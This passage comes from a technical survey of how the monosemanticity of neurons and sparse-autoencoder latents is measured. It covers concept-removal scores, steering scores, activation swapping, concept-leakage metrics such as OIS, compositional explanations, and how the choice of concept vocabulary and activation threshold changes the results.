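Both the distance and the difference rank the unit in the last row above U, even though nearly half of its damage is to sport. Both measures increase with the size of an effect as well as its specificity.

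The share has a different weakness, which is that small losses in many classes can outweigh a large loss in one. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so if a model classifies 40 of them correctly, one extra error is a relative loss of 0.025. Suppose that an expert is essential to one class and that removing it also causes one extra error in each of 200 others. The small losses add up to 5 and the main loss is 1, so the share is only 1/6, or 0.17. The distance, which squares each loss, is a more reasonable 0.35. It would be safer to report the size of the main effect, its share of the total loss and how much accuracies vary by chance.

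The distance also counts improvements as damage. If removing an expert raises accuracy on another class by 20%, the loss is −0.2, and squaring it worsens the score as much as a loss of 0.2 would.

### Full masking and partial suppression

Fereidouni and colleagues tested concept removal in language models by intervening on many units at once. They used the same data sets and SAEs as for their separability score, and a version of the difference in the table above. If $D$ is the drop in accuracy on the target concept and $D'$ is the average drop on the others, the score is

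$$\Delta = D - D'$$

They calculated the same difference for the model's confidence in the correct label. They also measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well.

Full masking sets to zero the units with the highest average activation on the target concept. Partial suppression leaves some of their activation in place. Fereidouni and colleagues compared four partial methods, including their own, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). This estimates the probability $p(c \mid x)$ that an activation $x$ came from the target concept $c$, treating all the concepts as equally common beforehand, and replaces the activation with

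$$\tilde x = \big(1 - p(c \mid x)\big)\, x$$

APP makes this change only when $x$ is within 2.5 standard deviations of the unit's mean for the target concept, because estimates further out are unreliable.

To remove law from unit U, APP would set every activation of 3 to zero, because only law produces that value. It would leave U's activations of 1 unchanged, because they all come from sport, whereas full masking would set those to zero too.

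These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, with the SAE that has about 65,000 latents and 93 active:

| Concepts | Units | Intervention | Accuracy lost on target | Accuracy lost on others | Difference | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Base model | Full masking | 0.284 | 0.187 | 0.096 | 16.9 |
| News topics | Base model | APP | 0.356 | 0.008 | 0.347 | 0.4 |
| News topics | SAE latents | Full masking | 0.674 | 0.071 | 0.602 | 4.8 |
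| News topics | SAE latents | APP | 0.624 | 0.022 | 0.601 | 0.2 |
| Parts of speech | Base model | Full masking | 0.710 | 0.594 | 0.115 | 22.9 |
| Parts of speech | Base model | APP | 0.276 | 0.051 | 0.224 | 0.6 |
| Parts of speech | SAE latents | Full masking | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Parts of speech | SAE latents | APP | 0.581 | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.3 |

For parts of speech, masking the latents was not selective. The equal losses suggest that the model could no longer do the task. For news topics, full masking lowered confidence in the correct label by 0.434 on the target topic and by 0.428 on the others, although it was as selective as APP when measured by accuracy. The model apparently still ranked the correct label first for most of the other texts, but with a much lower probability. A specificity score based on accuracy alone can miss this damage.

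In 38 of 40 comparisons across all the Gemma data sets and SAEs, APP was more selective in SAE latents than in the base model's units. With full masking, the latents did better in only 19 of 40. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that full masking is too crude to benefit from the better separation in SAEs.

The results also fit a less favourable interpretation, because APP can cleanly remove one concept from a unit that responds to several if each concept produces different activation values. The hypothetical unit that fires at four different strengths for four topics would be ideal for it. Success with APP is therefore evidence that activations are separable, not that each unit has one effect. Full masking is closer to a test of whether each unit has one effect, and the latents have no consistent advantage there. But it isn't a fair test either, because it selects units only by their activation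 on the target concept, so it will include some that are active on everything.

Full masking was generally less disruptive in the SAEs than in the base model for Gemma, but more disruptive for DeepSeek. In Gemma, it raised perplexity by 10.9 to 23.6 in the base model and by 1.7 to 16.3 in the SAEs. In DeepSeek, it raised perplexity by at most 6.9 in the base model but by up to 31.0 in the SAE. Even APP raised DeepSeek's perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1 in the SAE, compared with less than 0.3 in the base model. Concept removal was still usually more selective in the SAE, so the more selective intervention on labelled concepts could also do more harm to the model's general ability to predict text.

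### Deleting latents from a classifier

Filus and Pokuciński tested whether SAEs with higher monosemanticity scores make it easier to delete a concept. They trained a linear classifier on each SAE's latents to recognize 100 classes of photograph. For each class, they zeroed the 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 latents with the largest classifier weights and measured how far accuracy on that class fell.

They then compared 18 SAEs for each of three image models. When one latent was deleted, the correlation between an SAE's average Tversky score and its average loss of accuracy was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. With the MonoSemanticity score, the correlations were 0.88, 0.72 and 0.82. For CLIP, both correlations were close to zero when 32 latents were deleted.

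These correlations are between averages over whole SAEs, so they don't show that, within one SAE, deleting a higher-scoring latent has a clearer effect. The number of active latents could explain much of the relationship. Deleting one latent removes more of the classifier's information when only 10 are active on each image than when 64 are, and the Tversky score also has a higher minimum when fewer latents are active. Consistent with this, Filus and Pokuciński find larger losses from small deletions in the SAEs with fewer active latents.

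The test also measures only the strength of an effect on the target class, so a latent whose deletion ruined the classification of 20 classes would look as good as one whose deletion ruined only one. The deletion affects a classifier trained on the latents, so it shows which latents that classifier relies on, not which ones the original image model uses. A test of single latents would delete each one separately inside the model, record the losses on all 100 classes and compare the result with that latent's own score.

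### What activates a latent and what it does

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each latent two scores, one based on the tokens that activate it and the other on its effect. Both scores start from the logit lens, which multiplies the latent's direction by the model's output weights to find the tokens that the latent promotes most directly. Arad and colleagues call the list of the top 20 tokens $\ell$.

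The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent, $T$, that are also in the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. They find the token from the list that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

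$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ over its value without the intervention. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has its probability multiplied by 0.996. The score is therefore in effect the increase in probability of one promoted token.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate amplification had no clear effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

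Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in every layer of two Gemma models, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few latents scored highly on both, and some of those had indirect effects. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

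The output score helped identify latents useful for steering. Without selection, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. Keeping only latents with an output score above 0.9 raised this average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random groups of the same size made no significant difference. This result follows partly from the definitions, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

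AxBench, a public test of steering methods, is more independent because it grades whether the text contains the intended concept, reads fluently and follows instructions. Arad and colleagues report that selecting latents improves SAE steering by a factor of two to three, but they compare their results with the original published AxBench scores. Their own rerun without selection already scored higher than the published results. Compared with that rerun, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (an 86% improvement) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (21%).

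The work shows that the tokens that activate a latent are a poor guide to its effect, but neither score measures how many meanings a latent has. A latent that fires only on "Paris" and promotes only "France" has an input score of 0 because its trigger and effect don't match, even though both are specific. A latent that promotes both words about hair and words about courts can get a high output score if just one of those words becomes likely.

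The latent for "primary" also shows that a latent with a low output score can still have an intelligible effect. Writing "school" is a sensible consequence of a signal for "primary", but the score counts only tokens that the latent promotes directly. To measure specificity, researchers would need to take all the tokens whose probability changes, group them by meaning, and calculate what share of the total change falls in one group.

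### Testing an explanation by swapping activations

Amplification can push a unit to values it never normally reaches. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, avoid this by swapping activations between two real inputs. They use the method to test Bills and colleagues' automated descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

Suppose that a description says a neuron represents years. The model completes "The year after 2001 is" with 2002 and "The year after 1985 is" with 1986. The test runs the second prompt but gives the neuron the activation it had on the first. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 1986 to 2002. In general, if $z$ is the neuron's activation on the source input $s$, the explanation passes on the base input $b$ when

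$$\tau\big(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)\big) = \tau\big(M(s)\big)$$

Here $M_{a \leftarrow z}$ is the model with neuron $a$ fixed at $z$, and $\tau$ extracts the relevant behaviour, such as the predicted year. The success rate over many pairs measures the extent to which the neuron transmits the concept. Huang and colleagues require a task that the model solves perfectly, so that a failure is due to the explanation, not the model's own mistakes.

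Huang and colleagues sampled 300 neurons whose descriptions had simulation scores of at least 0.8. The descriptions were unreliable even as predictions of activations. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test inputs that matched its description, and only 50% of the inputs on which it fired matched the description. The swaps gave worse results, and they found no evidence that the neurons transmitted the concepts in their descriptions.

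This is good evidence against using such descriptions to decide which neuron to edit, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are wrong. The test requires one neuron's activation to carry enough information to change the model's answer. If GPT-2 XL represents a year with 50 neurons, swapping the activation of one of them will usually fail, even if that neuron responds only to years. Huang and colleagues suspect that the important structure is spread over many neurons.

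A successful swap wouldn't establish specificity either, because the same neuron might also encode the month or the country, which the prompt about years doesn't test for. The researchers would have to ask the model about those attributes after the swap and confirm that its answers stay the same. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of this kind for whole dictionaries: RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

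### Hidden and misleading effects

Redundancy can hide the effect of removing a unit. Suppose a model gives a legal answer whenever the combined signal from two latents exceeds 2, and each contributes 3. Removing either one leaves 3, which is still enough, so the answer changes only if the researcher removes both. SAEs often split concepts between similar latents, so this is probably common. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that latents whose directions closely resemble a classifier's direction for the target behaviour tend to steer about equally well. If several latents are interchangeable in this way, it makes sense to remove them both individually and as a group.

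Removing a unit, like amplifying it, can push its activation outside the normal range. A latent is usually zero, so setting it to zero leaves the network in a common state, but a coordinate of the base model is active on every input and may never be close to zero. Some of the perplexity increase from masking Gemma's base units could therefore come from putting the model in an unfamiliar state. Setting each unit to its average activation would be a less disruptive comparison.

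Amplification can push a latent much further outside its normal range, and an effect seen at such strengths may not occur in normal use. For the output score, Arad and colleagues add ten times the activation of the strongest latent on the prompt. If that latent is at 40 and the tested latent normally peaks at 5, the intervention adds 400, which is 80 times the tested latent's normal peak. The latent for hair worked well at a moderate strength, but when they amplified it too much, the model wrote nothing but "hair".

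Amplifying some latents produces no response, even at high strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the share with no response at any strength tested ranged from 2.7% in layer 20 to 46% in layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, even after discarding latents with almost no effect on the output at a reference strength. Increasing the strength until something changes might only show how the model breaks down. Testing several strengths within the unit's observed range would show whether the effect is already specific there.

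Later layers can also make a specific unit look unspecific. Suppose U responds only to court rulings, and a later neuron for official decisions uses U's signal to process both rulings and referees' calls. Removing U could then damage the model's answers about sport. This side effect is real, but it comes from the later neuron, because U itself never fires on sport.

Where the researcher intervenes matters for the same reason. Karvonen and colleagues point out that removing a latent for a word's first letter has no effect in later layers, once the model has copied that information from the word to the position where it makes its prediction. The latent may still be active on the word, but the model no longer uses it there. Fereidouni and colleagues avoid both problems by intervening just before the output, at the token where the model gives its answer, so their results measure only the direct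 effect of units in the last layer. For a unit in an earlier layer, a null result means little unless the researcher has also tried earlier layers and other token positions.

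## How the concept vocabulary changes a score

Intervention scores such as purity depend on a list of concepts, because researchers can record side effects only on the concepts they test. The choice of list can affect the score as much as the unit does. We can see this by rescoring unit U with a different list while keeping its activations the same.

Suppose that half of the 250 law passages are about criminal law and half about contract law, and that U fires on 40 of each. If the vocabulary has separate labels for the two, U's best match accounts for only 40 of the 100 passages in its firing set. If the vocabulary instead has the original four topics plus a fifth label, "legal dispute", that label covers all the law passages and the 20 sport passages that activate U, which are reports of disciplinary hearings. It therefore accounts for all 100 passages in the firing set.

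| Vocabulary | Best match | Purity | Coverage | IoU | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, sport, music, medicine | Law | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Law split into criminal and contract law | Either half | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| "Legal dispute" added to the original four | Legal dispute | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 | No clear value |

Entropy has no clear value in the last row because a passage can now carry two labels, so the shares add up to 2. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 1.36 bits, so entropy would get worse while purity got better. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* avoids the problem by defining a monosemantic neuron against a predefined set of concepts in which every input belongs to exactly one. Few real vocabularies work like this. A report of a disciplinary hearing, for example, is about both sport and a dispute.

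### Granularity

Härle and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can be monosemantic under one definition of a concept and polysemantic under another. They give this as a reason for using decision trees in their score, since the levels of a tree reflect levels of abstraction. But each tree predicts one fixed label, so it can't show how the score would change with differently divided labels.

U's own activations also can't show whether the two kinds of law are one concept, so that judgement has to come from outside the unit. U fires on 32% of the passages about each kind, at the same strength. But a unit could also fire equally on koalas and ice hockey, and nobody would treat those as one concept.

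Dividing purity by a label's share of the whole collection removes part of the effect. Law makes up 25% of the passages and 80% of U's firing set, a ratio of 3.2. Criminal law makes up 12.5% of the passages and 40% of the firing set, which is also 3.2, so splitting a concept evenly doesn't change the ratio. The ratio is 3.7 for "legal dispute" and 1 for a useless label such as "text", which covers everything. But the ratio is biased toward rare concepts. A unit with a purity of only 0.01 for a concept found in 1 passage in 10,000 gets a ratio of 100.

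### Missing concepts

If the collection contained no sport passages, U would have a purity of 1.00 and an entropy of 0, and nobody would suspect a second meaning. If it contained sport passages but nobody had labelled them, the result would depend on how the researchers treated unlabelled text. Counting it as "not law" would keep purity at 0.80, but the 20 sport passages would look like scattered mistakes. Discarding it would raise purity to 1.00.

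A missing label can also make a unit with one meaning look mixed. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a unit in an image classifier that matches cradles, buses and fire escapes. All three have vertical rails, but the Broden collection has no label for these, so the unit seems to respond to unrelated objects.

### Correlated concepts

When two concepts often occur together, a unit that responds to one will appear to respond to both. Suppose annotators also mark which passages are formal, and 90% of law passages and 20% of all others are. U fires on 72 formal and 8 informal law passages, and on 4 formal and 16 informal sport passages. Its purity for formal style is 0.76, almost as high as for law.

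U fires on 32% of law passages and 8% of sport passages in either style, so style makes no difference once we hold the topic fixed. But this conclusion depends heavily on the 25 informal law passages. If every law passage were formal and every other passage informal, we could not tell from the data whether U responds to law or to formal style.

Researchers have worked on this problem mainly in concept-bottleneck models, which predict a list of labelled concepts from the input and then predict the final answer from those concepts alone. Each learned concept is therefore a unit with an intended meaning, but it may also store other information about the input. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) calls this concept leakage.

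Leakage is hard to tell from ordinary correlation. In a widely used collection of bird photographs, for instance, the labels for different traits are highly correlated, so even a perfect detector of one trait would help to predict others. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) handles this with the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), calculated in three steps.

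1. For every pair of concepts $i$ and $j$, train a small network to predict the true label of $j$ from the learned version of $i$. Record its AUROC on test data as $\pi_{ij}$.
2. Do the same from the *true* label of $i$, and call the result $\pi^*_{ij}$. This is how well concept $i$ ought to predict concept $j$.
3. Combine the differences over all $k$ concepts:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\pi_{ij} - \pi^*_{ij}\big)^2}$$

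AUROC lies between 0.5 and 1 for any useful predictor, so each difference is at most 0.5, and the factor $2/k$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two labels, yellow belly and yellow breast, and each true label predicts the other with an AUROC of 0.90. If the learned concepts predict their own labels perfectly and also reach 0.90 on each other's labels, the score is 0. If they instead reach 0.98 on each other's labels, they must contain information about those labels that the true labels lack, and the score is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.08^2} = 0.11$. Without step 2, the learned concepts would look badly mixed in both cases.

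Because the OIS squares the differences, missing information also raises the score. If a learned concept predicts its own label with an AUROC of 0.90 instead of 1, the shortfall counts as impurity even though the concept is only inaccurate.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the OIS on two sets of artificial activations for five artificial concepts. In both sets, an activation lies between 0.95 and 1 if the concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent. In the pure set, its position within the range is random. In the impure set, each range has 16 narrow bins, and the bin encodes which of the other four concepts are present. With a threshold of 0.5, purity, coverage and IoU would be identical for the two sets. The OIS was 0.047 for the pure set and 0.226 for the impure one. The mutual information gap, an older measure of whether each unit captures a separate factor in the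 data, was 99.93% for both.

The OIS detected the hidden information, but probably not all of it. An impure activation determines all five concepts exactly, whereas one true label predicts another with an AUROC of only about 0.58, because the variables that generated the labels have a correlation of 0.25. A network that decoded the bins perfectly would therefore give a score of about 0.75. The pure set, which contains nothing extra, should have scored 0. The score therefore seems to depend on how much the small networks learn, although Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues consider it robust to the choice of predictor.

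Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found the same weakness in trained models. Some of the models they scored cannot leak, because the concepts are learned separately from the final task and then rounded to 0 or 1. These models had an OIS well above 0, about as high as that of models that leaked a lot. The OIS also varied widely when they recalculated it for a single model, because each calculation trains new networks.

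Their alternative keeps the subtraction but replaces the networks with mutual information, $I$, scaled by the entropies $H$. For any two variables $a$ and $b$, the scaled value is

$$S(a, b) = \frac{I(a, b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

With $\hat c_i$ for the learned concept and $c_i$ for its true label, the interconcept leakage score (ICL) is the amount by which the learned pair exceeds the true pair:

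$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ S(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - S(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

Taking the maximum with 0 means that an inaccurate concept no longer counts as leaky. A companion score measures how much more the learned concept reveals about the model's final answer than the true label does. Parisini and colleagues checked all three scores against an intervention test, in which they replaced the learned concepts with their true values and recorded how far accuracy fell short of what the final stage could achieve with true concepts. Across eight data settings, the correlation with this shortfall was between 0.49 and 0.84 for the companion score, between 0.41 and 0.86 for the ICL and between −0.06 and 0.82 for the OIS. The companion score systematically outperformed the OIS, but the ICL had a slightly lower correlation than the OIS in three of the eight settings, although Parisini and colleagues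 say that both of their scores systematically outperform it.

Other comparisons give the OIS mixed support. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that, on most data sets, the OIS agreed with a separate measure of how well models capture relationships between concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that the OIS could not identify models that detect a concept from the wrong part of the image. This is a different fault, which comparisons of predictions with labels are unlikely to reveal.

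None of these corrections can subtract a concept that nobody labelled, and in a concept-bottleneck model a missing label can change the units themselves. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from local biopsies. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not a labelled concept, so training may make the unit for tumour grade encode this too. Comparing tumour grade with the other labels would not reveal this leakage. The companion score might detect it, because the unit would predict the treatment better than the true grade does.

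For a single neuron or latent, the useful part of the OIS is one row of differences, which gives the unit's excess information about each of the other labels. To compute this row, we first have to choose the label the unit is supposed to represent. The full score for the bird collection's 112 labelled traits needs 12,432 networks, one for each ordered pair of different traits, so the full score suits a short list of concepts better than a whole dictionary.

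### The number and balance of concepts

Dividing entropy by its maximum, $\log_2 k$ for $k$ concepts, gives a unit that fires equally on every concept a score of 1 for any $k$, but other units' scores still depend on the vocabulary. U's entropy of 0.72 bits becomes 0.36 with four topics. If we add 12 topics on which U never fires, the entropy stays the same, but the divisor rises from 2 to 4 and the score halves to 0.18. If we instead split each of the four original topics evenly in two, entropy rises by 1 bit and the score becomes 1.72/3 = 0.57. The separability score of Fereidouni and colleagues also divides by $\log_2 k$, but a perfect detector's score still falls as the number of concepts grows.

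A larger vocabulary also makes a good match more likely by chance. Suppose a latent fires on five random passages, and the vocabulary has 1,000 unrelated labels that each apply to 10% of passages. There is about a 37% chance that at least one label fits four or more of the five passages, giving a purity of 0.80 or higher. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how high purity gets by chance.

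Even with a fixed vocabulary, purity depends on how many passages the collection has on each subject. U fires on 32% of law passages and 8% of sport passages. Its purity would be 0.94 with 1,000 law passages and 250 sport passages, and 0.50 with those numbers reversed. Calculating purity from the firing rates instead of the counts removes this effect and gives 0.32/0.40 = 0.80 in both cases. This is sensible if we want to know what U responds to. If we want to know how likely a passage is to be about law when U fires, we need to weight the rates by how common each subject is in ordinary text. Using unweighted rates also makes the division of concepts matter more, because splitting law in two counts the firing rate on legal text twice and raises its combined share from 0.80 to 0.89.

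### Wrong labels

Oikarinen and colleagues damaged labels on purpose to test the scores, but ordinary annotation errors can have just as large an effect, particularly for rare concepts. Suppose that 1,000 inputs in a million contain a concept, and a unit fires on exactly those. The annotators miss 10% of them and wrongly apply the label to 1% of the other inputs, which gives 900 correct labels and 9,990 false ones. The unit's purity is 0.90, but its IoU is 900/10,990, or 0.08.

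Rechecking the 100 unlabelled inputs on which the unit fires would correct the purity, but the IoU would still be only 0.09. Even rechecking every disagreement between the unit and the annotators would bias the scores in the unit's favour, because it would miss any errors they share.

### Combining labels with "or", "and" and "not"

Mu and Andreas enlarged the vocabulary differently, by letting labels combine into logical formulas. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognize scenes, and used 1,105 concepts from Broden. As in Network Dissection, they marked where each unit's activation was highest, here the top 0.5%, and compared those places with the labelled regions. They scored each concept on its own by IoU and kept the best ten. They then extended each of these with another concept, kept the ten best-scoring results, and repeated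 the process up to a set formula length.

The single-concept method labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula joins bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places with "or", and excludes football fields and railings. Its IoU is 0.17, and it describes the unit much better, as a detector of most kinds of sports ground.

| Maximum formula length | Mean IoU, image units | IoU, "bullring" unit | Unique explanations, image units | Unique explanations, language units |
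|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.05 | 42% | 39% |
| 3 | – | 0.12 | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | – | – | 99% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.17 | 100% | 100% |

The mean IoU rises by 68% when formulas can use up to ten concepts instead of one, but some rise was inevitable because the longer limit still allows the shorter formulas. Repeating the search with shuffled activations would show how much of the rise comes from having more formulas to choose from. The growing share of unique explanations, which Mu and Andreas take as a sign that units are specialized, is weak evidence because two similar units can easily get different formulas. With 1,105 concepts, there are over 200 million ways to join three of them with "or" alone. For example, "sink or toilet or bathtub" and "sink or toilet or countertop" both appear in the results and count as different explanations.

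"Or" is the operator that causes problems for measuring monosemanticity. "Law or sport" lowers U's IoU from 0.30 to 0.20, because U doesn't fire on most sport passages. But if the vocabulary has labels for exactly the passages that activate U, "court rulings or disciplinary hearings" gets an IoU of 1. If the sport passages that activate U were about penalty shoot-outs instead, "court rulings or penalty shoot-outs" would also get 1. Most people would see a common theme in the first pair and two meanings in the second, but their IoU is the same.

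Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas for a random sample of 128 units, and judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic. The margin of error from sampling is about 8 percentage points, before allowing for differences in judgement. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words were clearly related. Another 28 had a visual theme that wasn't apparent from the words, such as the vertical rails, and 10 detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue.

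They also found signs that a unit's response to unrelated concepts joined by "or" can affect the network's output. One unit that contributes to the prediction "clean room" also fires on ice and igloos, and when they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The change didn't occur in the other networks they tried. But pasting in an igloo alters many units at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of this one.

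The language units come from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The vocabulary consisted of the 2,000 most common words, parts of speech and measures of word overlap. IoU kept rising beyond a length of 30. Units with a higher IoU tended to be active when the model was less accurate (a correlation of −0.60, compared with 0.31 in the image network). Mu and Andreas explain that a vocabulary of surface features can match only units that rely on shortcuts, so a high score means something different in each model.

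Longer formulas can't make up for missing labels. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a formula built from the usual operators, "or", "and" and "and not", never matches where all its concepts are absent, so it misses any unit activity there. *CoSy* (2024) adds that researchers have to fix a formula's length in advance, and that the method needs images with labelled regions. The need for labelled regions applies only to the image version, since Mu and Andreas used whole-sentence labels for language.

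### Splitting latents with a second dictionary

Training finds an SAE's dictionary without human labels, but somebody still chooses the dictionary's size, which affects how finely it divides concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six latents can represent three colours and three shapes separately, so a blue square needs two active latents. With nine latents, each combination can have its own, and a blue square needs only one. Training rewards having fewer active latents, so it favours the combinations, and it causes absorption for much the same reason.

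Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in one layer of GPT-2 Small. They took an SAE with 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE to reconstruct the direction of each latent from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The one for Android split into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

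The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the directions. In GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of another random direction, so the latents clearly share a lot of structure. Leask and colleagues also gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong answers came from random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

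The Einstein latent can still be monosemantic in the usual sense. If it fires only on mentions of Einstein, its purity for "Einstein" is 1. The split shows that its direction has parts, not that it responds to unrelated inputs. The parts also depend on the size of the second dictionary, since one with more meta-latents might divide the Einstein latent differently.

Larger dictionaries subdivide the concepts in smaller ones and also add information that the smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found 657 latents in the larger one that had no close match in the smaller, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, so they carried information that it lacked.

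### Is there a correct vocabulary?

Monosemanticity can be treated as always relative to a stated granularity. Zhang and Wang define it for a set of concepts that the researcher fixes in advance at a stated level of detail. U's purity can then be 0.40, 0.80 or 1.00 without contradiction, because each figure uses a different concept vocabulary. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several SAE sizes and using whichever suits the task. Any unit will count as monosemantic if the label is broad enough. Choosing the vocabulary before looking at the units prevents this, and reporting purity at two or three levels of detail shows how much the result depends on the vocabulary.

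The alternative is that a network has a definite set of features that a correct vocabulary would list. According to Leask and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2023) conjectured that a large enough SAE might find these "true features". Toy models do have such a set, because the researchers created it. Zhang and Wang also lean towards this view in supposing that each layer has an ideal number of concepts. In their account, an SAE with fewer latents than this has to omit or merge concepts, and an SAE with more has to leave some latents unused or duplicate them. Here they assume that the layer has its own granularity, although their definition lets the researcher choose it.

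The GPT-2 results are evidence that larger SAEs will not converge on the true features. They are much weaker evidence that no such features exist, because the training objective rewards combined latents regardless of what the network contains. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether a definitive set of features exists.

Interventions could provide better evidence than more dictionaries. If swapping U's activation on a criminal case for its activation on a contract dispute never changes anything in later layers, then the network doesn't use U to distinguish the two, and splitting law into criminal and contract law would lower U's purity for a distinction that U doesn't carry. A unit that fired identically for court rulings and penalty shoot-outs would also pass this test, so the test can show that a division is too fine, but not that the concepts left undivided belong together.

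## How activation thresholds and example selection change a score

A unit's score also depends on which of its activations count as firing. Unit U's purity of 0.80 assumes an activation threshold of 0. Raising the threshold to 2 excludes the 20 sport passages, which activate U only at strength 1, and increases U's purity to 1.00. U's coverage of law stays at 0.32 because every law passage that activates U does so at strength 3.

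Zhang and Wang define a unit as monosemantic if the inputs on which its activation is at least $\epsilon$ share a coherent property, but they do not specify a value for $\epsilon$. If U's sport passages are unrelated to law, U is monosemantic at $\epsilon = 2$ and polysemantic at $\epsilon = 1$.

### When a higher threshold raises purity

Raising the threshold removes the weakest activations from the firing set. This increases purity if the concept is rarer among the removed inputs than among those that remain. That is usually the case, because many units are more specific when they fire strongly, but not always. Each unit in this table fires on 80 law passages and 20 others.

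| Strength on law | Strength on the other 20 passages | Purity at threshold 0 | Purity at threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 (sport) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 (sport) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3 (10 sport, 10 music) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 (sport) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last unit's purity score is the most misleading. It rises just as U's does, but only because the best-matching concept changes from law to sport. Comparisons of purity across thresholds should therefore keep the concept fixed, or at least name it at each threshold.

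### Six ways to choose the inputs

Researchers use at least six rules for deciding which activations count.

| Rule | Purity of U | Units it favours | Units that rarely or never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% of activations | 1.00 | Units that are specific at their peak | Zeros fill the quota |
| Any non-zero activation | 0.80 | Latents with few stray weak activations | Tiny firing sets can be pure by luck; silent units have no score |
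| Above the unit's mean activation | 0.80 | For latents, nearly the same as above | As above, unless the researcher assigns silent units a score |
| The 60 strongest examples | 1.00 | Units that fire often and are specific at their peak | Zeros fill the list |
| Equal numbers from each tenth of the non-zero activations | 0.80 | Units that are as specific when weak as when strong | Researchers usually leave them out |
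| All activations, weighted by strength | 0.92 | Units whose other meanings are weak | A few inputs decide the score; silent units have none |

For each unit, Network Dissection keeps the top 0.5% of activations by choosing the cut-off $\tau$ so that $P(a \ge \tau) = 0.005$ over all positions in all images. This makes units with different scales comparable, but it also limits the score. If a concept covers a share $s$ of the pixels, and $s$ is above 0.005, even a perfect detector can't have an IoU above $0.005/s$. For a concept that covers an eighth of all pixels, as sky might, the limit is 0.04, so no unit could exceed the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues require of a detector. The rule also works poorly for SAE latents, because they fire rarely. A latent that fires on 0.14% of tokens has zero activation on 72% of the tokens in its top 0.5%.

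Counting any non-zero activation works for latents but not for residual-stream coordinates, which are non-zero on nearly every input. Under this rule, any such coordinate would have a purity of about 0.25 for law, regardless of what it responds to most strongly.

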